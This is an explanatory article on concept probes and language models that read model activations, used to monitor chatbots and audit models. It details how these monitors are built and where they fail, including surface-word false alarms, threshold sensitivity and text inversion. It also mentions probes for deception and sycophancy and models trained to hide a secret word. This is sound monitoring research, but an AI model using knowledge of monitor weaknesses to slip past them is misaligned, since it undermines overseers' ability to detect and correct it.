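# Concept probes and general-purpose language models as readers of model internals

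## Three ways to ask whether a model represents a concept

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. A concept probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether some property holds, such as the user being in danger or the model's answer being false. A general-purpose language model can do a similar job by reading the conversation and giving a verdict or, after special training, by taking in the numbers themselves and describing their content in words. Developers use these methods to monitor deployed chatbots and to audit models before release.

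Probing is the oldest of these practices. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear probe to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced it in 2016. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, places the first boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as word class and sentence length from a network. Models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers date from 2024, and most of the work on them is from 2025 and 2026.

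### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and its vectors have 8,192 entries. An activation is the vector at one token position after one layer. A message of 60 tokens produces 4,800 activations in Llama-3.3-70B, or about 39 million numbers.

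Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name comes from each layer adding to its input instead of replacing it. After 31 layers, the vector over a token is its starting vector plus 62 additions. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how attention in these models reaches only backwards. The activation over a word therefore carries nothing about later words, and the activation over the last word of a message can carry information from the whole message.

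### The concept and its labels

Suppose a user sends a chatbot this message: "I've had a headache since Tuesday so I've been taking paracetamol, two every couple of hours, plus the cold and flu sachets at night. Feeling a bit sick now. Anyway, can you help me write an email to my boss saying I'll be off tomorrow?"

The right answer to "is this user at risk of serious harm?" is yes, although the user asks for an email and uses no word for danger. Two tablets every couple of hours is far more than the packet allows, cold and flu sachets usually contain paracetamol as well, and nausea can be an early sign of an overdose.

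A concept is a property of a text, or of a model's internal state, that people can name and, in principle, mark as true or false. "User at risk of serious harm" is an example. Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units that humans have no name for. The narrower sense is the useful one for detection, because somebody has to write down either examples of the concept or a question about it.

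A label is the "true" or "false" attached to one example. Labels are judgements, and their quality limits every method trained or tested on them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, studied a concept closely related to the example concept: whether a conversation is one in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each text from 1 to 10 for stakes and again for its confidence in the rating, and they discarded texts with middling stakes or low confidence. A text's tone can conflict with its label. One training text labelled low-stakes describes people who starve and wait "in agony" while their friends argue about dinner. In their summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with the labels 86.7% of the time and with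 each other 77.6% of the time. This is decent support for the labels, but the annotators still disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of the cases, even after the filter had removed the most ambiguous ones.

### One message, three methods

A probe receives only activations. McKenzie and colleagues took theirs from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, the target model, which is the model whose internal states are being examined. Their simplest probe has one weight for each of the 8,192 entries of an activation. It computes a weighted sum at every token and averages the results into one score. They trained the weights on about 8,000 short, labelled texts that GPT-4o had written for the purpose, and left the target model unchanged. For the paracetamol message, the probe would output a score such as 0.74, which a threshold turns into yes or no. The probe gives no explanation and can't be used for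 any other question.

A text reader is a language model that receives the transcript together with a question. It needs no access to the target's internals, and a capable model needs no training for the task. McKenzie and colleagues asked the reader to label transcripts "high-stakes" or "low-stakes". They computed a score by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, which also avoided the refusals that were common on their test data. They tried four prompt templates, and the choice could change accuracy a great deal, particularly for the smaller readers. An open-ended question would produce a paragraph instead, perhaps saying that the dose is over the limit, that the sachets add to it and that the user should call a doctor tonight.

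The text reader can be the same model as the target. McKenzie and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B in both roles. As the reader, it classifies the transcript in a separate run, without access to the activations from the first run.

An activation reader is a language model that receives the target's activations in place of the transcript. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt that consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, they add one activation from the target to the reader's own residual stream. In the example, the prompt would be "Layer 40", sixty placeholders and "Is this user at risk of serious harm?", without the word "paracetamol". A language model has to learn to use such input, and Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, most of which were unrelated to the tasks they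 later tested it on. The reader can reply with a yes or no, or with a sentence, such as one saying that the user is unwell and may have taken too much of a medicine.

They call a reader of this kind that takes arbitrary questions an Activation Oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, read activations without asking a question. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

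The methods differ in what goes in, in how much training they take, and in whether the form of the answer is fixed in advance:

| Method | Input | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | A few thousand weights, for one concept | Fixed: a score |
| Text reader, prompted | Transcript and question | None | Fixed or open |
| Text reader, fine-tuned | Transcript | A whole language model, for one concept | Fixed: a score |
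| Activation Oracle | Activations and question | Add-on weights for a whole language model, for many questions | Open, or yes/no |
| NLA | Activations | Two language models, without labels | Open: a description |

The table includes a fine-tuned text reader because McKenzie and colleagues also tested one. They put a classifier in place of the part of a language model that produces words, then trained the whole model on the same synthetic texts as the probe. A text reader can therefore be as narrow as a probe. An activation reader can answer with a score instead of prose. For example, StateWitness, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), scores questions about deception by the margin between two forced choices.

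### Two meanings of "prompting a large model"

A natural objection to training a probe is that one could just prompt a large model, but this could mean giving the model either the transcript or the activations. A result for one set-up does not carry over to the other. McKenzie and colleagues find that a prompted Llama-3.3-70B catches more high-stakes conversations than their probe, but Llama was reading text, so the comparison does not show how an Activation Oracle would have done.

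The reverse also holds. In one of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word but never state it. The prompts do not contain the word, so a text reader that gets only the prompt has no evidence of it, but the oracle sometimes extracted the word from the activations. That success is no reason to expect the oracle to beat a text reader on the paracetamol message, where the text contains all the evidence.

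*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compares language models that read only a transcript with ones that can also make up to five calls to an activation-based tool, such as an Activation Oracle. Each model estimates the probability that a claim about the target's behaviour under changed conditions is true. Barez and colleagues report that the tools brought no improvement over the transcript alone. Finding this required separating the two kinds of predictor instead of grouping them all as "prompted models". The result covers one type of task and two target models (Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B), so it may not apply to activation readers in general.

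A text reader works on any transcript, including one from a closed commercial model, while an activation reader needs access to the target's internals. Developers usually have to train a new activation reader for each target.

### Scoring the answers

Two measures recur in this literature. Both start from scores and labels, and ten invented messages are enough to compute them. Two methods, A and B, have scored each message for risk of serious harm:

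| Message | At risk? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a food delivery out by the emergency exit, feels guilty | No | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Chest pain and a numb arm, asks if it can wait until morning | Yes | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Mixed two cleaning products, eyes are burning | Yes | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Smells gas, asks how to relight the boiler | Yes | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| The paracetamol message | Yes | 0.74 | 0.48 |
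| Jokes about rewiring the shower with the power on | Yes | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| "Starving" while friends argue about dinner | No | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Asks about overdoses for a crime novel | No | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Wants a plan for a first 10 km run | No | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Wants a lasagne recipe for eight | No | 0.05 | 0.08 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. With method A, each positive outscores every negative except the one about the emergency exit, which gives 20 of 25 pairs and an AUROC of 0.80. With method B, the three obvious emergencies each outscore all five negatives (15 pairs), the paracetamol message outscores three and the shower joke two, which also gives 20 pairs and an AUROC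 of 0.80.

In use, though, a monitor needs a threshold, which people choose by how many false alarms they can tolerate. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the threshold lets through. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of true cases caught at that threshold. If no false alarm is acceptable, method A catches nothing, because its highest score belongs to a negative, the emergency exit, and method B catches three out of five. If one negative in five may get through, method A catches all five and method B still catches only three. So when two methods have the same AUROC, which one is better can depend on the threshold.

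The emergency-exit row is based on a real failure. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a harmless message about a food delivery and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". Their main results show the same gap between the measures. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model baseline.

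Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If a service has a million conversations a day and a thousand of them involve a user at risk, the probe would flag 430 of that thousand and nearly 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 24 would be correct. This problem doesn't show up in a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, like the ones McKenzie and colleagues built. Small test sets also make a 1% rate hard to measure. The smallest of their six has 86 transcripts, half of them negative, so a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%.

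### Choosing a method

A team can use all three methods if it can name the concept in advance, as when it wants to find users at risk. If it suspects that a model has some bad habit but doesn't know which one, it can't train a probe, because a probe detects only the property that its labels mark. In a summary of the Activation Oracle work, Anthropic hopes that oracles can act as probes "on demand", with a written question in place of a training set. It also acknowledges that an oracle answers only the questions people think to ask. An NLA needs no question, but someone still has to read its descriptions and notice what matters.

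If the concept has a name, the next question is whether labels exist or are easy to make. A prompted text reader can be used without labels, but checking its accuracy requires some. The number of checks also matters. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that, once the target model has computed its activations, a probe needs about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor, which makes it feasible to check every message. An oracle has to generate several tokens for each answer, which takes more compute than producing the activation did, but this hardly matters to an auditor with twenty questions about one model.

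It also matters whether the question is about the text or about the model. A doctor could tell from the message alone whether the paracetamol user is at risk, and a text reader with good medical knowledge may well judge this better than the chatbot does. But a text reader can only guess from the transcript whether the chatbot's activations represent the danger. Probes and activation readers work from the activations themselves, but a probe may respond to a correlated feature, such as talk of tablets. An activation reader may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and reason from that, a confound that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Anthropic describes a target model that has picked up several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, a conclusion the oracle might draw itself. Similarly, an oracle could recover "two every couple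 of hours" from the activations and work out the overdose on its own, so its correct "yes" would be weak evidence that the chatbot had done so.

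## How a concept probe is built

To build a probe like the one that scored the paracetamol message, a researcher collects texts, labels them for the concept, runs the target model on each one and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then pools the activations over the tokens of each text, fits a classifier and picks a threshold.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the technique on image models. They used ResNet-50, a network that names the object in a picture, and trained a linear classifier at each of several successive layers to name the object from that layer's output alone. The error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. Later layers can't contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, so the probes improved because the later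 layers put the information in a form that a weighted sum could pick out. When a linear probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in a form the probe can't use.

### Texts and labels

A probe can learn any feature that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, even if that feature is not the concept. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, certain words revealed which class a message belonged to. They therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about each one in varied languages, tones and lengths. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and discarded the messages it classified most confidently. Their probe's false alarm over the "emergency" exit suggests that these steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

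Matched pairs are another defence. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, they presented each of 306 true statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement's wording can't reveal the label because it is the same both times. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, 29% of the negative examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. A probe that detects only agreement should misclassify these, but Bajwa and Poesio did not score them separately.

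### Layer and tokens

The researcher also decides which tokens to use. In one of the deception pairs, Bajwa and Poesio used only 7 of 56 tokens, those of the statement itself, because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive". In their high-stakes data, they left out the formatting tokens, which are the same in every message and made up 53% of the total, because including them diluted the average.

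Early layers mostly carry surface features. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions in the activations of true and false statements. One separates true from false in affirmative sentences but reverses the two in negated sentences, while the other works for both. At layer 7, the first explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second about 10%, but by the middle layers the second explains more. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers. The best layer also depends on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio's selection procedure picked layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

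### Fitting the classifier

Suppose each message has a single activation with two entries instead of thousands. In the invented numbers below, the first entry rises with both medicine and danger, and the second is high when a message is about medicine. The last four columns show the scores from four ways of fitting a probe to these messages.

| Message | At risk? | Activation | Difference of means | With correction | Logistic regression | Cosine |
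|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paracetamol message | Yes | (6, 4) | 12 | 24 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Smells gas, asks how to relight the boiler | Yes | (2, 0) | 4 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Asks about overdoses for a crime novel | No | (3, 4) | 6 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Wants a lasagne recipe for eight | No | (1, 0) | 2 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The difference-of-means probe draws an arrow from the average negative activation, μ⁻, to the average positive one, μ⁺, and measures how far each activation x lies along it:

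θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = θ · x

Here μ⁺ is (4, 2) and μ⁻ is (2, 2), so θ is (2, 0). The gas leak scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 and the crime novel scores 6, which puts them in the wrong order. The novel's medical content raises its first entry, and the second entry can't offset this because θ gives it zero weight.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe and give a correction for such interference. It uses the covariance matrix C, which records how the entries vary together within each class:

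score(x) = θ · C⁻¹x

The four activations differ from their class averages by (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Averaging the squares and products of these entries gives C, with rows (2.5, 3) and (3, 4). Its inverse has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 2.5), so the corrected direction is (8, −6). This direction subtracts the medical content, and any threshold between 8 and 16 now separates the classes. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Otherwise, they use the plain difference of means.

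Logistic regression searches for the weights w and the offset b directly:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The fit minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over positives and −log(1 − p) over negatives. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the weighted sums are 5, 1, −1 and −1, which σ turns into the scores in the table, and the average loss is 0.24. Doubling w and b doesn't move the boundary between the classes, but it cuts the loss to 0.10, because the gas leak now scores 0.88 and both negatives 0.12. The fit could keep increasing w and b forever, pushing the scores closer to 0 or 1 without changing how any message is classified. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty grows with the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty grows with their absolute sizes, which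 pushes many of them to exactly zero.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also test a probe with no fitted weights at all. It compares the angles between an activation and the two class averages, or centroids:

score(x) = cos(x, μ⁺) − cos(x, μ⁻)

The cosine ignores the length of an activation vector. The vectors for the gas leak and the lasagne recipe point in the same direction, so both score 0.19, although one is twice as long as the other.

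The toy data were built to expose the weakness of the simple methods, and results on real data are more mixed. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the classes), reasonable accuracy for difference of means, and weaker results for small neural networks. On test data that differed from the training data, Bajwa and Poesio got the best results from logistic regression for deception and high stakes, and from difference of means for sycophancy. Marks and Tegmark found the methods about equally accurate on larger models, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations usually changed the model's true-or-false answers more than adding the logistic-regression direction did.

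### Pooling over tokens

A message of 60 tokens has 60 activations at the chosen layer, and the probe has to turn them into one score. If sₜ = θ · aₜ is the score of the activation aₜ at token t, the common rules are:

| Pooling | Score for the text | Kind of concept it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all sₜ | A property of the whole conversation |
| Maximum | Largest sₜ | A cue at one token, anywhere in the text |
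| Max of rolling means | Largest average over a window of consecutive tokens | A cue that fills a passage |
| Last token | sₜ at the final token | A cue at the end, or a property the model has worked out by then |
| Softmax | Weighted average of sₜ, with weights proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) | A few strong cues within a wider context |
| Attention | Weighted average of v · aₜ, with weights proportional to exp(q · aₜ) | A cue whose position the probe must learn to find |

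The softmax rule has a temperature, φ, that brings the result close to the mean when it is high and close to the maximum when it is low. The attention rule learns a vector q, which sets how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which scores each token for the concept. McKenzie and colleagues credit the attention rule to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

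Suppose the message about the emergency exit has token scores of 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and the paracetamol message has 1, 2, 2, 3, 2. The mean correctly ranks the paracetamol message higher, at 2.0 against 1.2. The maximum gives it 3 against 6, and softmax pooling with φ = 5 gives it 2.1 against 2.7, so both rank the messages in the wrong order. But the 6 could instead mark a real threat in the middle of a travel plan. The maximum would then be right, and the mean would be wrong because the harmless tokens dilute the threat's score. McKenzie and colleagues saw this kind of dilution in their attention probe, whose score fell when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

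In their main tests, the mean, softmax and attention rules did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The last-token rule consistently did poorly. The maximum rule came close to the best three only on a set of medical dialogues, where the stakes may have depended on particular words. On one of the same test sets, Bajwa and Poesio also found that probes for high stakes did better when they used every token, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for last-token probes.

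For sycophancy the order reversed, and a last-token probe did best with an AUROC of 0.88. The replies in their data follow a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging across tokens diluted the signal. Their attention probe did nearly as well, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer word. Learned attention can also focus on the wrong words. In a request about a jammer, McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave "jammer" a high concept score but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes.

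"Max pooling" has two meanings in this literature. McKenzie and colleagues take the largest score, while *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each entry of the activation before scoring. This second method did best on two of that paper's three tasks, which concern social and governance content in text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly on their own tasks, and they doubt that single entries of an activation are meaningful. All of these rules have difficulty with long inputs, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* proposes new probe designs for such inputs.

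### SAE probes

In the toy example, each activation mixes danger with medicine. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network meant to undo such mixing. It is trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Ideally, one feature would respond to danger and another to medicine.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features. To build a probe, they ran the labelled activations through the SAE and computed, for each feature i with value zᵢ:

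dᵢ = |average of zᵢ over positives − average of zᵢ over negatives|

They kept the features with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those alone. In the toy example, an ideal medicine feature would drop out here, because each class contains one medical message. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that this selection ignores differences in scale between features. A feature that averages 40 on positives and 37 on negatives ranks above one that averages 1 and 0, even though the second may separate the classes better.

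Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on SAE features on 113 datasets and found no consistent gain over ordinary probes. The SAE was supposed to help because it has already learned, from a large amount of unlabelled text, which patterns tend to occur in activations. A classifier that chooses among a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training set, which should matter most when labels are few or wrong.

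The features can also be easier to inspect than a list of weights. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe could have revealed the same pattern, because it also scored punctuation highest when they ran it over other text.

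### Choices that use up labels

Researchers use most of the labels to fit the probe's weights, but they also need some to choose the layer, the pooling rule, the strength of the penalty and the threshold. They usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best on a validation set of examples left out of the fit. With 80 layers, six pooling rules and eight penalty strengths, there are 3,840 possible probes. If the validation set is small, the best probe will owe part of its score to luck, so an unbiased estimate of accuracy requires another set of labeled examples that was not used to fit the probe or choose its settings.

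Cross-validation allows every labelled example to be used for both training and testing. McKenzie and colleagues split their training data into five parts, fitted a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly, so using layer 31, which they took from an earlier run, probably reduced accuracy only slightly.

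Even this may require too many labels when positive examples are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some probes on a single positive example, so for their main results they fixed the settings in advance instead of holding back a validation set. For their spam task, they used the layer chosen by Kantamneni and colleagues. Bajwa and Poesio likewise took the strength of their L2 penalty from an earlier study of deception. Borrowing settings saves labels, but the settings may suit the new concept poorly.

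The threshold depends on the few negatives with the highest scores. With 200 negatives, a false-positive rate of 1% allows only two false positives, so one odd or mislabelled text can move the threshold a long way. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, shows how much a change in threshold can matter. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

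A threshold chosen on one kind of data can also work poorly on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets its threshold on a validation set, by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses. It then tests the threshold on different kinds of data, so that the reported error includes the effect of this change in data.

### What the finished probe puts out

A finished probe outputs one score for one concept. Logistic regression gives a score between 0 and 1, but this is not necessarily a reliable probability. If a probe is calibrated, about 74% of the messages it scores at 0.74 are positive. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes were poorly calibrated and consistently underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. Platt scaling can turn raw scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to labelled examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025)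 applies it to a support vector machine.

A probe's calibration holds only for a given share of positives. If a probe is calibrated on test data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a score of 0.74 means odds of about 2.8 to 1 that the user is at risk. In a service where one conversation in a thousand involves an at-risk user, the same score means odds of about 2.8 to 999, or a probability of roughly 0.3%.

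With mean pooling, a developer can colour each token by its score to see which words raised the overall score, but not why. Each new question requires new labels and a new probe, even when researchers append the question to the text before saving the activations.

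## How language models are trained to read activations

An activation reader doesn't need new labels for each question, but there are no correct descriptions to train it on, because nobody can list everything an activation contains. The designs researchers have tried since 2024 differ mainly in what they use instead. Patchscopes and SelfIE use no substitute, Activation Oracles mostly use facts about the surrounding text, Predictive Concept Decoders use the words that come next, and natural language autoencoders use the activation itself.

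### Untrained readers

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text, saves an activation, and gives a second copy of the model a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Summarise this message: X. The message is about". The researcher replaces X's starting vector, or its activation at a later layer, with the saved activation, and the copy continues the sentence. For an activation from the end of the paracetamol message, a good continuation would be "someone who feels sick after taking tablets".

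A copy of the target model can read the target's activations because it has the same weights. A direction that stands for illness in the target's middle layers should have much the same effect in the copy's middle layers. The copy's early layers are less suited to reading these activations because they normally handle vectors that come straight from the vocabulary. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fed activations from a middle-to-late layer into an untrained copy as starting vectors, the copy produced nonsense.

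Karvonen and colleagues used an untrained copy as a baseline, and it scored near chance on seven classification tasks. They suspect the copy was sensitive to the prompt's format, so the score may understate what an untrained copy can do.

The copy was originally trained to continue text plausibly, and it has never been trained to interpret activations correctly. If the inserted vector has little influence, the copy will continue the sentence based on the words around the gap, and the result can look just like a real reading.

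### Activation Oracles: inserting the activation

Researchers can train a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues credit this step to Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, who named the task LatentQA in 2024. Pan and colleagues' training data covered only questions about the instructions an assistant had received. The Activation Oracle uses the same idea with broader data and a different way of inserting the activation.

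Let h be the oracle's own vector at a placeholder token and v the activation from the target. With ‖v‖ for the length of v, the new vector at the placeholder is:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5). Adding this to h gives h′ = (3, 9). If v were (0, 200), h′ would be the same. This norm matching lets researchers insert vectors of very different sizes, such as SAE features or the difference between two activations, without choosing a scale for each. But the oracle gets no information about the activation's length, so the toy activations for the gas leak, (2, 0), and the lasagne recipe, (1, 0), would be identical inputs to it, just as they got identical scores from the cosine probe.

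LatentQA replaced h with v instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the vectors grew 20-fold over training with insertion at layer 0 and 100,000-fold with insertion at layer 1, so they switched to addition. They insert at layer 1. Inserting at layer 0 instead lowered scores by 1% to 11% on Llama-3.3-70B but made no difference to training loss on the two smaller models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that layer 1 works better because vectors at the first layer barely resemble those at later layers, but after that they change slowly from one layer to the next. An activation from the middle of the target would therefore fit in better once the oracle's own vectors have passed this early change.

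### Activation Oracles: a million questions

The answers that Karvonen and colleagues train on come from three sources:

| Training data | Examples | Source of the activations | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Web pages and chat logs, in equal parts | What are the next 12 tokens? | The tokens themselves |
| Classification | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets, 48,000 texts from each | Is this statement true? | Yes or no |
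| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Chats in which an instruction sets the assistant's character | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |

Context prediction supplies most of the examples because it needs no labels and can use any text. The oracle predicts the tokens either before or after the activations. The classification data include Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, along with datasets on sentiment, grammatical tense and other properties. The system-prompt questions come from Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data.

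The same model can both produce the activations and learn to read them. The oracle is the target plus an adapter, a set of add-on weights. With the adapter off, the model reads a text and produces activations from a point 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through its layers. With the adapter on, it reads the placeholders and the question, and training adjusts the adapter to make the stored answer more probable. For the Claude Haiku 3.5 version, the researchers trained all the weights and used replacement instead of addition.

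Training on broader data improved results, and in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the best score came from using all the data. To test whether this was only an effect of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues also compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each. The mixture that was 60% context prediction did better on most measures than the one with only classification and system-prompt questions, although it contained fewer real questions. Training on the system-prompt questions alone was also sensitive to the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The resulting oracle identified a user's hidden gender 91% of the time with the best learning rate, but only 65% with the second-best.

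Training rewards the oracle for producing the words of the stored answer, regardless of how it arrives at them. Since the stored answers are mostly facts about the text, the oracle can get a perfect score by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues try to limit this by giving the oracle a single activation in two-thirds of the classification examples, because it can solve many of these tasks from the reconstructed text when it gets activations for the whole sequence. The objective also doesn't reward the oracle for saying that an activation doesn't contain the answer, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers when its confidence is low.

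### Better questions for the oracle

*Building Better Activation Oracles* traces some of the oracle's faults to the LatentQA data. Many of the questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the few activations the oracle is given may not contain those details. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess or give general answers.

The replacement questions come from the target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits this reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations over that text. Suppose the target, given the paracetamol message, writes "The user wants an email to their boss. But that dose is far too high." The split could come after "boss", and the question could be what the target will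 bring up besides the email. The activations before the split may already reflect the concern about the dose, which the first part does not mention.

The new recipe makes three other changes. Context prediction uses text generated by the target instead of web pages. The oracle receives activations from five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, instead of one. The injected vector is twice as strong, which in the example above would turn (3, 4) into (3, 14).

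AObench, a set of eleven tests published with the recipe, measures the effect. One test checks whether the oracle can tell if the target is about to revise its reasoning, and another checks whether the oracle's descriptions are specific. Scores are adjusted for chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. Changing only the text for context prediction raised the score to 0.274, and changing only the question-and-answer data raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. All the changes together raised it to 0.435. Doubling the injection strength added little to the overall score, but it raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

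The gain appeared on most of the tests, although the paper calls the improvement marginal in capability and substantial in ease of use. The same team built the training recipe and the benchmark, and several of the tests concern the target model's chain of thought, which is also the source of the new training data. Part of the gain may therefore come from a closer match between the training data and the tests.

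Training on the new data still rewards agreement with a stored answer. The team also tried to reward good answers directly, using a language model as the judge. The judge's criteria included whether an answer was specific enough to be false and whether it changed when the activations came from a different context. This improved some scores and lowered others, mainly because the judge could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

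### Predictive Concept Decoders

An Activation Oracle gives an answer but no record of what in the activation led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that people can inspect between the activation and the answer. An encoder reduces each activation to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, a copy of the target model with an adapter, answers questions using only these lists.

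For an activation a, the encoder computes:

a′ = E · TopK(W · a + b)

W has one row of weights for each concept, and b has one offset for each. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and E turns the result back into a vector the decoder can take as input. The table below shows the results of applying an invented encoder with three concepts to the toy activations from the probe example.

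| Message | Activation | Danger: 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 | Medicine: x₂ | Cookery: −x₁ − x₂ + 2 | Kept if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paracetamol message | (6, 4) | 5 | 4 | −8 | Danger |
| Smells gas, asks how to relight the boiler | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Danger |
| Asks about overdoses for a crime novel | (3, 4) | −1 | 4 | −5 | Medicine |
| Wants a lasagne recipe for eight | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | Cookery |

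Each concept is a weighted sum plus an offset, so it is a linear probe. The danger column uses the weights of the logistic-regression probe for these messages. The paracetamol message strongly activates both danger and medicine, but the last column shows that the bottleneck keeps only danger. A decoder would therefore lack the information to describe what the danger involves.

The real encoder has 32,768 concepts and keeps 16 per token. It is in effect a large bank of probes, except that nobody chose the concepts or labelled any examples. Huang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together on web text, which they cut into passages of 48 tokens. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the first 32 tokens. The encoder takes the activations over tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder has to predict the last 16 tokens, s₁ to s₁₆, from the concept lists c:

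loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, c)

In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any list. A concept outside the top 16 gets no training signal from this loss, so it can't recover by itself. The researchers added a second loss that finds the inactive concepts closest to the current activation and moves their weights towards it. This kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

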